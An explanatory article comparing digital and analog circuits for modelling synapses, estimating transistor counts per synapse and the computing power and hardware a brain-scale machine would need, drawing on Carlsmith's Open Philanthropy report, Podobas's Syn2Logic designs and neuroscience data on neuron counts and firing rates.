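# Digital and analog computation: how many transistors it takes to model a synapse, and what this means for brain-scale AI

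## Digital, analog and graded signals in circuits and in neurons

A synapse is the junction where one nerve cell, or neuron, passes a signal to another. Each synapse has a strength, called its synaptic weight, which sets how much an arriving signal changes the voltage of the receiving cell. The synapse both stores and applies this weight, in a structure 200 to 500 nanometres across. A digital computer uses separate circuits to store the weight, multiply and add, all built from transistors that act as on-off switches. A synapse may hold and apply a continuous quantity, and the number of transistors needed to copy it affects how large a machine would have to be to match a brain.

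### Switches and smooth currents

A digital device represents a quantity by one of a fixed set of separate states, in practice a string of 0s and 1s. An analog device represents it by a physical quantity that varies continuously, such as a voltage or a current. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a quantity that decays at a rate proportional to its size, dx/dt = −λx. The digital program starts from x = 1 and moves forward in time steps of 0.01. At each step it multiplies the rate of change by the step length and adds the result to x. The analog machine needs one integrator, a circuit that sums its input over time, with its output multiplied by λ and fed back to its input. When the machine is switched on, the output voltage decays. A neuron's voltage follows roughly the same equation as it returns to its resting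 level.

Digital and analog computers can compute the same functions. Ulmann and colleagues cite a proof of this for real-valued functions over a bounded range. An idealised analog computer with infinitely precise quantities could compute more, but not if its results had to withstand small disturbances. So a digital copy of a synapse is possible in principle, and only the resources it would need are in doubt.

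Digital and analog circuits are both built from transistors. In a transistor, the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls the current between two others. Digital circuits switch the gate voltage between well above a threshold, where the transistor conducts, and well below it, where almost no current flows. Analog circuits use the range in between, where the current varies smoothly with the gate voltage. Below the threshold, the small current grows exponentially with that voltage, so a single transistor can compute an exponential, which takes a digital circuit many steps.

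Transistors used as switches combine into logic gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the standard design uses six transistors. Each wire carries one bit, a 0 or a 1. Each added wire doubles the number of possible patterns, so n bits can represent 2^n levels. Four bits give 16 levels, and eight give 256. A digital circuit that represents a continuous weight has to round it to the nearest level.

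Heat and interference make every voltage jitter, which limits the precision of analog signals. Suppose 0 volts stands for a 0, 1 volt stands for a 1, and the jitter is about 10 millivolts. In a digital circuit, the next logic gate still swings fully to one side or the other, so the error goes no further. An analog voltage keeps its jitter, and each later stage adds more. Over the same 1-volt range, only about 100 analog levels can be told apart. Precision here means the number of bits needed to label the levels that remain distinct despite noise. Since 100 is between 2^6 = 64 and 2^7 = 128, the voltage has between 6 and 7 bits of precision. The same measure applies to synapses and binary numbers, so their precision can be compared with that of a voltage.

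Engineers also use the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Power rises with the square of voltage, so the ratio in this example is about 10,000. One more bit of precision doubles the number of levels, which requires four times the ratio. A digital designer gets the extra bit by adding a wire and the gates to process its signal.

### One multiplication, done two ways

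To multiply a weight of 6 (110 in binary) by an input of 5 (101), a digital multiplier does long multiplication. This is easy in binary because an AND gate can multiply two single bits. The three digits of the input produce three rows: 110, 000 shifted left one place, and 110 shifted left two places. Adding the rows gives 110 + 0000 + 11000 = 11110, which is 30.

To multiply two n-bit numbers, the plain version of this circuit needs n² AND gates and n(n − 1) one-bit adders. A full one-bit adder takes 28 transistors in a common textbook design. A 4-bit multiplier therefore has 16 AND gates and 12 adders, some of them simpler than full adders, and uses nearly 400 transistors. Doubling the number of bits quadruples the AND gates and more than quadruples the adders. These counts exclude the memory that holds the weight and the circuit that keeps the running total.

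The analog version relies on Ohm's law, by which the current through a component equals its conductance (how readily it lets current flow) times the voltage across it. For example, multiplying a conductance of 6 microsiemens by a voltage of 5 millivolts gives a current of 30 nanoamperes. *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) does this with memristors, components whose conductance can be changed electrically and then holds its value. The memristor stores the weight as its conductance and multiplies by it, much as a synapse does.

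Addition needs only a shared wire. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire sum, so if a second memristor delivers 20 nanoamperes, the wire carries 50. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) extends this to a grid, with a memristor at every crossing of an input row and an output column. If v_i is the voltage on row i and G_ij the conductance where it meets column j, the current on that column is

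I_j = Σ_i G_ij v_i.

The grid computes all its products at the same time. Each product is part of a multiply-accumulate operation, in which a circuit multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. Performing this operation inside the array that stores the weights is called in-memory computing.

A working grid needs more hardware than the formula suggests. Conductances are never negative, but weights often are, so *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* uses two memristors for each weight and subtracts one column's current from the other's. *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* also gives a variant that feeds in each input a second time with its voltage inverted. Current can leak through neighbouring memristors and corrupt the result, so designers often put a transistor beside each memristor to block it. Each column needs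 an amplifier to read it, and if the rest of the machine is digital, the grid also needs converters between analog and digital values. Even so, a signed weight takes up two memristors and perhaps two transistors in the grid, while a digital multiplier takes hundreds of transistors. The digital product is exact, though, and the accuracy of the analog one is limited by noise and by how precisely the conductances are set.

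### The same terms applied to a neuron

A neuron receives signals mostly on branching extensions called dendrites and sends signals down a long fibre called the axon. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the process. Inputs at the synapses raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. These changes are graded signals, meaning their size varies continuously, and they combine in the dendrites somewhat as currents do on a shared wire. If the voltage reaches a threshold, ion channels open and the neuron fires a spike, or action potential, which is a brief and roughly all-or-nothing voltage pulse.

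The signal in the axon looks digital. The axon regenerates the spike along its whole length, so the spike travels long distances without fading, whereas a graded voltage dies away (Zbili, Rama and Debanne, 2016, *Dynamic Control of Neurotransmitter Release by Presynaptic Potential*). A logic gate restores a clean 0 or 1 in much the same way. Engineers who design neuromorphic chips, which are organised as neurons and synapses, often accept this comparison. For example, *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* (2013) treats spikes as effectively digital events. The match is imperfect because bits in an ordinary processor change on the ticks of a clock, while a spike can come at any moment, so its timing is continuous even though its height is not.

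When a spike reaches the end of the axon, it lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of a chemical transmitter. The transmitter comes in small packets called vesicles, so the cell releases a whole number of them. According to figures Carlsmith cites, the probability that a spike releases a vesicle at a given release site ranges from below 0.1 to above 0.9. The transmitter opens channels in the next cell and shifts its voltage by a graded amount. The synaptic weight summarises the expected size of that shift, and the lowest estimates of how many distinct levels it can take are two. Activity changes the weight over time, which neuroscientists call plasticity and presume to be the basis of learning.

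The all-or-nothing spike simplifies the arithmetic. Because the input is either 0 or 1, the circuit doesn't need to multiply. It adds the weight when a spike arrives and does nothing otherwise. Carlsmith counts a spike's arrival at a synapse, in the simplest model, as one addition, or one FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the binary counterpart of scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. In artificial neural networks, the output of each unit is usually a many-valued number, loosely comparable to a firing rate, and each connection requires a multiply-accumulate, or two FLOPs. A circuit that handles individual spikes still needs memory and an adder, but not the 400-transistor multiplier used in this second model.

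Certain cells in the retina and inner ear depart from this sequence and release transmitter in proportion to their voltage, without spikes. Zbili and colleagues describe analog-digital transmission in other neurons, where a spike triggers the release but the sending neuron's voltage before the spike scales the amount. Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, compared electronics with neurobiology and concluded that the brain probably computes with a hybrid of analog and digital. Asking whether the brain is digital or analog is therefore too coarse. In a typical neuron, the voltage is graded in the dendrites and all-or-nothing in the axon, the transmitter comes in countable packets, and the next cell's response is graded again. An engineer copying the neuron has to choose a representation for each stage.

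### How many neurons, synapses and spikes

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that so small a sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women used the same counting method and gives a range of 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group produced the lower count, still defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He answers the criticism of the sample size by stressing how hard post-mortem research on human brains is. The dispute hardly matters for estimates of computing power, because the other quantities are uncertain by factors of ten.

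Synapses are harder to count than neurons because they are visible only under an electron microscope and decay soon after death. Carlsmith found that most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 1e14 to 1e15 (100 trillion to 1 quadrillion) in the whole brain. Density measurements are consistent with this range. Figures in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) imply about 3.3e14 synapses in the cortex alone (the brain's folded outer layer).

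The average firing rate is the most disputed of the three numbers, because estimates based on energy use differ from those based on electrode recordings. Lennie estimated the rate from the energy available for spikes. The human cortex uses about 3.4e21 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, each minute. Half of that drives the pumps that maintain voltages across membranes, and most of the pumps' share goes to keeping cells at rest. About 3.9e20 molecules a minute remain for spikes. The pumps use about 2.2e9 molecules per spike, largely because of the currents each spike sets off at thousands of synapses, so the 19 billion cortical neurons can average 0.16 spikes per second each. When Lennie adjusted the uncertain assumptions so that spikes needed less energy, the figure rose to 0.94. On the central estimate, an average of 1.8 would require more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

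Electrode recordings show higher firing rates. Schonhaut, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta*, recorded 1,854 units (single neurons, or small groups that the electrode could not separate) in 28 neurosurgical patients navigating a virtual environment. The median rate was 2.0 spikes a second, and half of the units fell between 0.8 and 5.0. The brain's total spike rate depends on the mean, which fast-firing cells raise above the median. The skewed distribution in this study implies a mean of around 5 spikes a second, about thirty times Lennie's central figure.

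Much of the gap probably arises because electrode recordings favor active cells. Experimenters traditionally pushed an electrode slowly through the cortex until they found a cell that was firing vigorously, according to the 2022 review *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*. Hundreds of neurons lie within range of the tip at any point, so the need to search suggests that most of them are quiet, and one estimate is that more than 90% are silent. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* therefore divides electrode figures by about ten and estimates 0.1 to 2 spikes a second.

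Recordings that miss silent cells may overestimate the average firing rate by less than tenfold. In one area of mouse cortex, *Sub-threshold neuronal activity and the dynamical regime of cerebral cortex* (2024) compared silicon probes, which detect only cells that spike, with whole-cell recording, in which a pipette attaches to a cell whether or not it is firing. The probes measured a rate of 6 spikes a second and the pipettes 4, and the difference disappeared when silent cells were excluded. But the mice were performing a task, and the rate in one busy area is weak evidence of the average over a whole brain. Electrode arrays in human cortex typically record 0.1 to 1.4 spikes a second, according to *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, a 2021 review, though some studies found 4 to 7.

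The energy budget has errors too. It builds on an earlier budget for rats that, according to the 2022 review *Synapses*, took the energy per spike from squid axons. Mammalian axons are more efficient. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025) also concludes that the standard budgets overstate the energy used by spikes, and that they may understate the energy used to recycle vesicles. Correcting the figure for spikes cannot close the gap on its own. Conduction accounts for only about 40% of a spike's energy in Lennie's breakdown, so even if it used no energy, the sustainable rate would rise from 0.16 to just under 0.3.

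The energy method deserves more weight because it covers every neuron, including those that electrodes miss. Carlsmith also relies on it and adopts an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Multiplying this rate by 1e14 to 1e15 synapses gives 1e13 to 1e15 spike arrivals each second. An average of 10 spikes a second would raise the upper figure to 1e16.

At these rates, a synapse receives a spike every one to ten seconds on average. Digital chips run at a few billion clock cycles per second, so a single fast circuit could in principle simulate a great many synapses in turn, which is called time-sharing.

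## The view that each synapse needs hundreds or thousands of transistors

A synapse stores a weight, applies it to each signal, spreads the signal's effect over several milliseconds, and changes the weight with experience. A digital designer has to build a separate circuit for each of these functions. If every synapse needs its own set, a machine that models a whole brain becomes enormous.

Mead's *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) gave the classic version of the argument. He estimated that a digital machine switched about 10,000 transistors for each operation. In his account, designers throw away most of what a transistor can do by reducing it to a 1 or a 0, and then use AND and OR gates "to reinvent the multiply". Charging the wires between transistors increased the energy by another factor of 100, so an operation used about a million times the energy of switching one transistor.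 Mead thought that digital designers could avoid much of the energy loss in the wires by moving data over shorter distances, but that the factor of 10,000 would remain as long as they built arithmetic from gates.

Mead's figure of 10,000 transistors is for an operation in a general-purpose computer. A circuit that handles only the few bits a synapse needs can be much smaller, and its size can be calculated from the gates it contains.

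### Counting the gates

A synapse with a 5-bit weight can have 32 levels. When a spike arrives, the circuit has to add the weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. Processors keep such numbers in static memory, which holds each bit in a loop of four transistors and uses two more to read and write it, so the weight takes 30 transistors. Five AND gates, at six transistors each, pass on the weight if there is a spike and zeros otherwise. The running total needs more bits than the weight because thousands of synapses feed it. A 16-bit total has room for about 2,100 weights of the maximum size, and a 16-bit adder made of 28-transistor full adders takes 448 transistors. The whole synapse therefore takes about 500 transistors, excluding the memory for the running total, which all of the neuron's synapses share.

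A graded input takes more transistors because the circuit has to multiply. A plain 8-by-8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates (384 transistors), 48 full adders (1,344) and 8 half adders (about 120), which add two bits instead of three. The total is roughly 1,850 transistors, not counting those needed for storage and accumulation.

| Part | 5-bit weight, spike input | 8-bit weight, 8-bit graded input |
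|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weight | 30 | 48 |
| Gates or memory for the input | 30 | 48 |
| Multiplier | none | 1,850 |
| 16-bit adder | 448 | 448 |
| Total | about 500 | about 2,400 |

If weights are never negative, the spike-driven synapse needs fewer than 400 transistors, because the upper 11 positions of the first adder only have to pass on a carry, which half adders can do. The count for the graded synapse is too low. The largest product nearly fills 16 bits, so adding a second one that size would overflow the running total. A designer would have to round the products or widen the adder by about a dozen bits, at 28 transistors each.

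Published counts are of the same order of magnitude. Embedded Computing Design's *Building Analog Neuromorphic Compute Units to Better Perform MAC Operations* gives several hundred transistors for a simple 4-bit multiply-accumulate circuit and a few thousand for an 8-bit one. Carlsmith reports Sarpeshkar's estimate of about 3,000 transistors for an 8-bit digital multiplication, and also cites 32-bit multipliers with 21,579 to 32,369 transistors. The plain layout used here would need about 33,500 for 32 bits, slightly more than the largest of these. The totals therefore depend heavily on how much precision a synapse has.

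For a brain with 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the spike-driven design needs 5e16 to 5e17 transistors and the graded design 2.4e17 to 2.4e18. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion. The smallest total would require about 240,000 Blackwells, and the largest more than 11 million. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) cites a projection that processors will reach 1 trillion transistors by the first half of the 2030s. Even with those processors, a brain-scale system would need 50,000 to 2.4 million chips.

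### Filtering over time

The 500-transistor synapse delivers its whole effect the instant a spike arrives. In a real synapse, the transmitter opens ion channels that close over several milliseconds, so the effect rises and then fades. This shape matters because two small inputs may make a neuron fire only if their effects overlap. Engineers call a circuit that spreads a signal over time like this a filter.

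A digital filter has to calculate the decay step by step. Suppose the synapse stores a 16-bit value and updates it every millisecond. At each step the circuit subtracts a sixteenth of the value and, if a spike has arrived, adds the weight. Dividing by 16 in binary needs no transistors, because it only requires connecting each wire four places further down. The stored value then falls to 37% of its starting level in about 15 milliseconds. The subtraction and the addition each need a 16-bit adder, and with the memory they take about 1,000 transistors. An effect that rises before it fades needs a second stage fed by the first, which takes another 1,000. The two-stage filter therefore increases the size of the spike-driven synapse from about 500 transistors to 2,500. A working version would be larger, because registers that change at every step usually take around 20 transistors per bit instead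 of 6.

Sarpeshkar made a similar allowance in 2010, but counted operations instead of transistors. According to Carlsmith, the multiplication takes at least one FLOP and the synapse's 20-millisecond filter response takes 40, or two per millisecond. Filtering and learning together take at least 50 FLOPs per spike, which leaves about 10 for learning. Sarpeshkar assumed 240 trillion synapses and an average of 5 spikes a second, which gave a lower bound of 6e16 FLOP/s for the brain. The simplest model of a synapse, with one addition per spike, would need a fiftieth of that at the same firing rate.

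Most of the transistor count depends on the filter, and neuroscientists disagree about whether a model needs such a detailed one. Carlsmith thought it plausible that the time course of a synapse affects when a neuron fires, in ways that matter to the brain's performance. But two of the experts he consulted, Anthony Zador and Adam Marblestone, thought a model could probably summarise the time course with little computation or leave it out. Marblestone also warned that ignoring its shape altogether would give wrong outputs, because incoming spikes have to coincide and add up properly.

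There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that each synapse needs its own filter. If the effects of all synapses decay by the same fraction in each step, their sum does too. A neuron can therefore add the weights that arrive in each millisecond to a single decaying total and get the same result as if each synapse had its own filter. Filtering then takes 2,000 transistors per neuron, which is negligible when divided among thousands of synapses.

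The shortcut fails where the effects of synapses don't simply add up. One type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, responds slowly and lets through more current when the cell's voltage is already raised, so one synapse's effect depends on its neighbours' activity. An expert told Carlsmith that these receptors make a neuron's behaviour more complicated to model. A group of synapses with different time courses would also need several filters instead of one.

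In *Synaptic computation*, Abbott and Regehr (2004) describe how the effect of a signal can vary enormously with recent activity on either side of the synapse, and how the changes last from milliseconds to months. A faithful model has to track that history and adjust the synapse's weight accordingly. Carlsmith guessed that the faster changes alone require at least a few FLOPs per spike, which is well below Sarpeshkar's 50 but still several times the computation needed for a single addition.

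### Learning

The most detailed recent evidence for a high count comes from Podobas (2026), who used *Syn2Logic*, a software tool that turns the equations of a neuron or synapse into a digital circuit. Podobas designed four synapses that learn and estimated the silicon area of each in a 7-nanometre process.

The simplest learning synapse follows pairwise spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. It gets stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker if the sending neuron fires shortly after. The circuit keeps a trace for each neuron, a number that jumps when the neuron fires and then decays. When the receiving neuron fires, the circuit raises the weight in proportion to the sender's trace, and when the sender fires, it lowers the weight in proportion to the receiver's trace. A learning synapse therefore has to store and update at least three numbers, the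 weight and two traces, instead of just the weight.

The other three rules need more circuitry. Triplet STDP doubles the number of traces. Reward-modulated STDP keeps a record of which synapses were recently active and changes their weights when a reward signal arrives. The Bayesian rule, BCPNN, sets the weight from estimates of how often the two neurons fire separately and together, which requires a logarithm. For each rule, Podobas used the fewest bits that kept the error within 5% of a reference simulation. He compared the circuit area with that of a typical human synapse, about 0.1 square micrometres.

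| Learning rule | Bits after the binary point | Area (square micrometres) | Multiple of a biological synapse | Rough number of transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise STDP | 8 | 60 | 600 | 2,600 |
| Triplet STDP | 9 | 106 | 1,059 | 4,600 |
| Reward-modulated STDP | 20 | 538 | 5,383 | 23,000 |
| BCPNN | 19 | 1,270 | 12,699 | 55,000 |

The figures in the last column are converted from area, since Podobas gives no transistor counts for the synapses. Two larger designs in the same paper average 0.09 to 0.10 square micrometres per standard cell, a ready-made gate that design software uses to assemble a chip. At that size, the smallest synapse would contain 600 to 700 cells. The conversion assumes four transistors per cell, as in the simplest two-input gate, but many cells contain more. The results could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

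At 60 square micrometres each, 1e14 synapses would cover about 6,000 square metres, the area of more than 7 million Nvidia H100 processors, which Katti and colleagues list at 814 square millimetres each. With the Bayesian rule, the area would be about 20 times larger. Neurons are a much smaller obstacle. The smallest artificial neuron in Podobas's comparison has 4 to 55 times the area of a biological one, depending on the type of cell, but the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons.

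These areas are estimates from design software and a predictive model of a 7-nanometre process, not measurements of finished chips. They also depend on choices that have little to do with the synapse. The triplet rule takes 106 square micrometres if the circuit rounds after every operation and 374 if it rounds only at the end. An application that tolerates more error could use fewer bits. For the Bayesian rule, Podobas found that 14 bits after the binary point are enough if the error can reach 15%. He concedes that the comparison with biology is unfair in one respect, because real synapses are packed in three dimensions and his circuits are flat. These caveats make the exact multiples less meaningful, but they are far too small to eliminate a 600-fold gap.

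The choice of learning rule matters more than any of these details, and neuroscientists have not settled which rule the brain uses. By the estimates Carlsmith collected, a simple rule in which the weight depends on the activity of the two neurons takes 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Learning by gradient descent, the standard method in artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has many internal variables that change at different speeds, might multiply it by 2 to 30. Some changes in the brain are also slow or rare, so a circuit for them would hardly ever be in use. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks.

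In an online forum discussion, Jacob Cannell, who writes about the efficiency of the brain, estimated that imitating a synapse takes 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, which is higher than the gate count. Besides multiplying by a weight of about 8 bits, the synapse he describes sends the result down a wire, updates receptors that store both the weight and a measure of uncertainty about it, and sometimes decodes the timing of spikes or handles signals that travel backwards from the receiving cell.

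Cannell attributed the range to the research literature but named no study that counted the transistors. The Syn2Logic areas give it some independent support, since the two most complicated learning rules convert to about 23,000 and 55,000 transistors. But pairwise STDP converts to only about a quarter of Cannell's minimum, and a synapse that doesn't learn can need just a twentieth of it. His range is therefore reasonable for a synapse with a complicated learning rule but much too high as a general figure.

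Another participant in the discussion objected to the whole method. Simulating the particles of a gas might take 1e15 FLOP/s, but that doesn't mean the gas performs 1e15 useful operations a second. Similarly, a synapse may take many operations to simulate because its chemistry is complicated, while contributing something much simpler to thought. Cannell replied that neuroscience and the success of artificial neural networks both indicate that synapses do compute something like a weighted sum. This is a good reason to count the multiplication and the addition, but a weaker reason to count everything else that happens in a synapse, because most artificial networks work without it.

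### The same functions in analog circuits

The case for a high digital count rests partly on a comparison with analog circuits, which can perform several of these functions with very few transistors. According to Sarpeshkar, as quoted by Carlsmith, multiplying two currents at 8-bit precision takes 4 to 8 transistors in an analog circuit and about 3,000 in a digital one. An analog circuit can also store the weight as electric charge on a piece of silicon surrounded by insulator. Mead pointed out that this charge stays there indefinitely and directly controls the current through a transistor.

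The contrast between analog and digital circuits is clearest for the filter. When a capacitor, which stores charge, is connected to a resistor, its voltage decays exponentially without any adders, registers or time steps. The decay time is the resistance multiplied by the capacitance. A decay time of 20 milliseconds with a one-picofarad capacitor requires a resistance of 20 billion ohms, which a transistor can provide when its gate voltage is far below the threshold. Katti and colleagues compare an analog filter made of two basic components with a digital one that needs dozens of logic blocks. *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits* (2019) models an analog synapse as two amplifiers that convert voltage into current. A basic amplifier of this kind has five transistors, so the synapse would need about ten.

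A circuit with few transistors isn't necessarily small or efficient. Capacitors take up space, and *Hardware-Friendly Synaptic Orders and Timescales in Liquid State Machines for Speech Classification* (2021) notes that a synapse needs more of them for each additional timescale in its response. An analog signal also needs an amplifier to drive the next stage without distortion. In the 250-nanometre process that the paper considers, that amplifier covers about 1,000 square micrometres and uses 100 to 500 microwatts. A signal with only two levels needs just a pair of inverters, which cover about 10 square micrometres and use about 0.1 microwatts. If each synapse needed its own amplifier, much of the saving in area and power would be lost, but synapses that add their currents on one wire can share an amplifier.

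The digital multiplier's 3,000 transistors produce an exact result, which the analog circuit can't do. But if a synapse is itself noisy, an exact copy is more precise than the synapse it models. The comparison therefore shows that imitating a synapse's physics with logic gates takes many transistors, but not that a useful digital model has to imitate all of that physics.

### One circuit for every synapse

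All the brain-scale totals in this argument come from multiplying the transistor count of one circuit by the number of synapses. Some designers do build networks with a separate circuit for each synapse. *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits* describes a type of digital network with a multiplier and an adder in every synapse. Podobas's tool also gives each synapse its own arithmetic, which makes the circuits fast, but he acknowledges that this suits only small and medium-sized networks. *Stochasticity and Robustness in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) notes that even with nanometre-scale transistors, digital synapses with several bits of precision use so much area and power that few fit on a chip.

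Circuits like these would be idle almost all the time. Podobas also designed a model of the 302-neuron nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and estimated that it could run at 127 million clock cycles a second on a custom chip. At that speed, a circuit dedicated to one synapse in the human brain would be idle for at least 100 million cycles, on average, between spikes. Podobas points out that many neuromorphic chips use this idle time for time-sharing.

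Each synapse needs its own stored weight because the weights differ. In the spike-driven design, storing the weight takes 30 of the roughly 500 transistors. The remaining 470 form gates and an adder, and a brain-scale machine needs 1e14 copies of these circuits only if no synapses share them.

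## The view that shared low-precision arithmetic is enough

If synapses share their adders, the number of arithmetic circuits depends on how many spikes arrive each second, not on how many synapses there are. Carlsmith based his main estimate of the brain's computing needs on this spike count. He credits the estimate's simple synapse model to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

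### One addition per spike

Because a spike is all-or-nothing, each arrival counts as one addition in the model, while each connection in an artificial network takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. But if the network's many-valued input represents a firing rate, a neuron needs several spikes to convey it. A rate conveyed by ten spikes takes ten additions in the spike model but two operations in the artificial network, or a fifth of an operation per spike.

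The additions can also be low-precision. Floating-point numbers usually have 32 or 16 bits, while the estimates of synaptic precision that Carlsmith collected range from a quarter of a bit to about 5 bits. He guesses that 8-bit operations would be adequate.

In this model, a synapse that receives no spike needs no computation. The saving is large, because updating every synapse a thousand times a second would take 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second. Ordinary AI hardware often multiplies by zero anyway, but some newer chips are designed to skip the zeros, and Carlsmith regards the waste as an engineering problem.

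The brain's synapses receive 1e13 to 1e15 spikes a second, so modeling them at one operation per spike takes the same number of FLOP/s. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 operations per spike, which raises the top of the range to 1e17 FLOP/s.

These budgets are meant to be large enough to do what the brain does, not to estimate the minimum. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the work, compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might use fewer. Likewise, if many neurons carry the same noisy signal, a model may not need to include every synapse.

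### What the hundredfold margin has to cover

The one-addition model leaves out the randomness of transmitter release, the time course of its effects, and learning. If any of these needs far more than 100 operations per spike, the budget is too small.

Random release is the easiest to add. Suppose a synapse has a weight of 10 and releases transmitter on 30% of spikes. The machine can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and add the weight only if the number is below 0.3. That takes one random number and one comparison on top of the addition. Modeling a synapse with several release sites takes a draw from a binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in several tosses of a biased coin. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that drawing from an approximation of this distribution would take little computation.

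An even simpler model adds the average effect, 3, every time. If 1,000 spikes arrive at synapses like this one, the random version gives a total of 3,000, plus or minus about 145, or 5%. The average is therefore a good substitute for a neuron that combines many weak inputs, but a worse one when a few strong synapses determine whether the neuron fires. Many network models leave out the randomness, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates it in more complicated ways, which a coin toss would not capture.

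The time course is harder to model. Sarpeshkar's allowance of 40 operations per spike for filtering fits within the hundred operations. The alternative is one filter per neuron, which works where the effects of synapses simply add up, but the filter has to run even when no spikes arrive. A two-stage filter makes four additions every millisecond, so 86 billion neurons need about 3.4e14 additions a second, about thirty times the lowest figure for the synapses.

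Carlsmith found the same pattern in models of when a neuron fires. The brain has far fewer neurons than synapses, but these models usually update each neuron at least a thousand times a second. Eugene Izhikevich's simplified model, which reproduces many kinds of firing pattern, takes 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the ion channels in the membrane, takes 120 FLOPs per neuron per tenth of a millisecond, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary and uses it as his upper estimate. His range for firing is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, the same as for synapses.

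One experiment suggests that this budget is far too low. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. They needed seven layers, but one hidden layer of 128 units was enough when they removed the voltage-dependent current through NMDA receptors from the simulation. Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network takes about 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2e21 for the whole brain, which is 20,000 times his upper budget.

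He gives the result limited weight, because a smaller network might do as well and the imitation had to match both spikes and voltage to the millisecond. Predicting a system can also take more computation than the system could usefully perform. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean the hurricane could do the supercomputer's other work. These points cast doubt on the figure of 2e21, but they don't show that 100 operations per spike are enough where NMDA receptors matter.

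Carlsmith allows a separate 1 to 100 operations per spike for learning. Adding this to his allowance for transmission would double the upper figure to 2e17, but he works only to the nearest factor of ten. Several of the experts he consulted favoured numbers in this range. He also used Lennie's estimate that maintaining voltages and sending spikes take more than half of the cortex's energy. If computation were proportional to energy, including learning would less than double the total. This is weak evidence, because a chemical process can use very little energy and still take many operations to simulate. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued for a higher figure because the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

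The margin is therefore comfortable for random release and simple filtering, but less secure for learning and for dendrites whose inputs interact.

### One adder for ten billion synapses

Suppose an adder completes a billion additions a second, a rate below the clock speed of a modern processor. When a neuron with 1,000 synapses fires, the machine looks up the list of those synapses in memory. For each one, it reads the weight and the receiving neuron's running total, adds them, and writes the new total back. If the memory is fast enough, the adder finishes the list in a microsecond. At 0.1 spikes a second, the neuron fires once every ten seconds on average. In that time the adder can process 10 million such neurons, so the whole brain would need about 8,600 adders.

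The number of adders needed rises with the number of synapses and the firing rate. The low budget of 1e13 to 1e15 operations a second requires 10,000 to 1 million adders. A 16-bit adder has 448 transistors, so the total is between 4.5 million and 450 million transistors. The neurons' filters need about 340,000 more adders, which brings the maximum to about 600 million transistors, or about 0.3% of the number in one Blackwell processor. The same spike-driven model needed at least 5e16 transistors when each synapse had its own circuit.

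Even the upper budget of 1e17 operations a second would require only about 230 billion transistors, slightly more than one Blackwell has, if every operation were an 8-bit multiplication followed by an addition. The machine would need 100 million circuits of about 2,300 transistors each. These counts are minimums because a working processor also needs circuits for control and for moving data, but the true numbers could be a hundred times higher and still be small beside the earlier totals.

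Sharing the adders does not reduce the number of weights. At 5 bits each, 1e14 to 1e15 weights fill 63 to 625 terabytes. The machine has to read one weight for each spike that arrives, or 6 to 625 terabytes a second. Static memory uses six transistors per bit, so the weights would take 3e15 to 3e16 transistors, tens of millions of times as many as the adders use. Dynamic memory, which computers use as main memory, needs only one transistor and one capacitor per bit, but it usually sits on separate chips, so the weights have to travel further to reach the adders.

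The machine also has to store where each synapse leads. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, more than seven times as many as the weight takes. A designer could use shorter addresses for connections between nearby neurons, or generate the connections from a rule instead of storing them. Izhikevich did something like the latter in his brain simulation because, according to Carlsmith, storing all the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more memory than he had. His program instead regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

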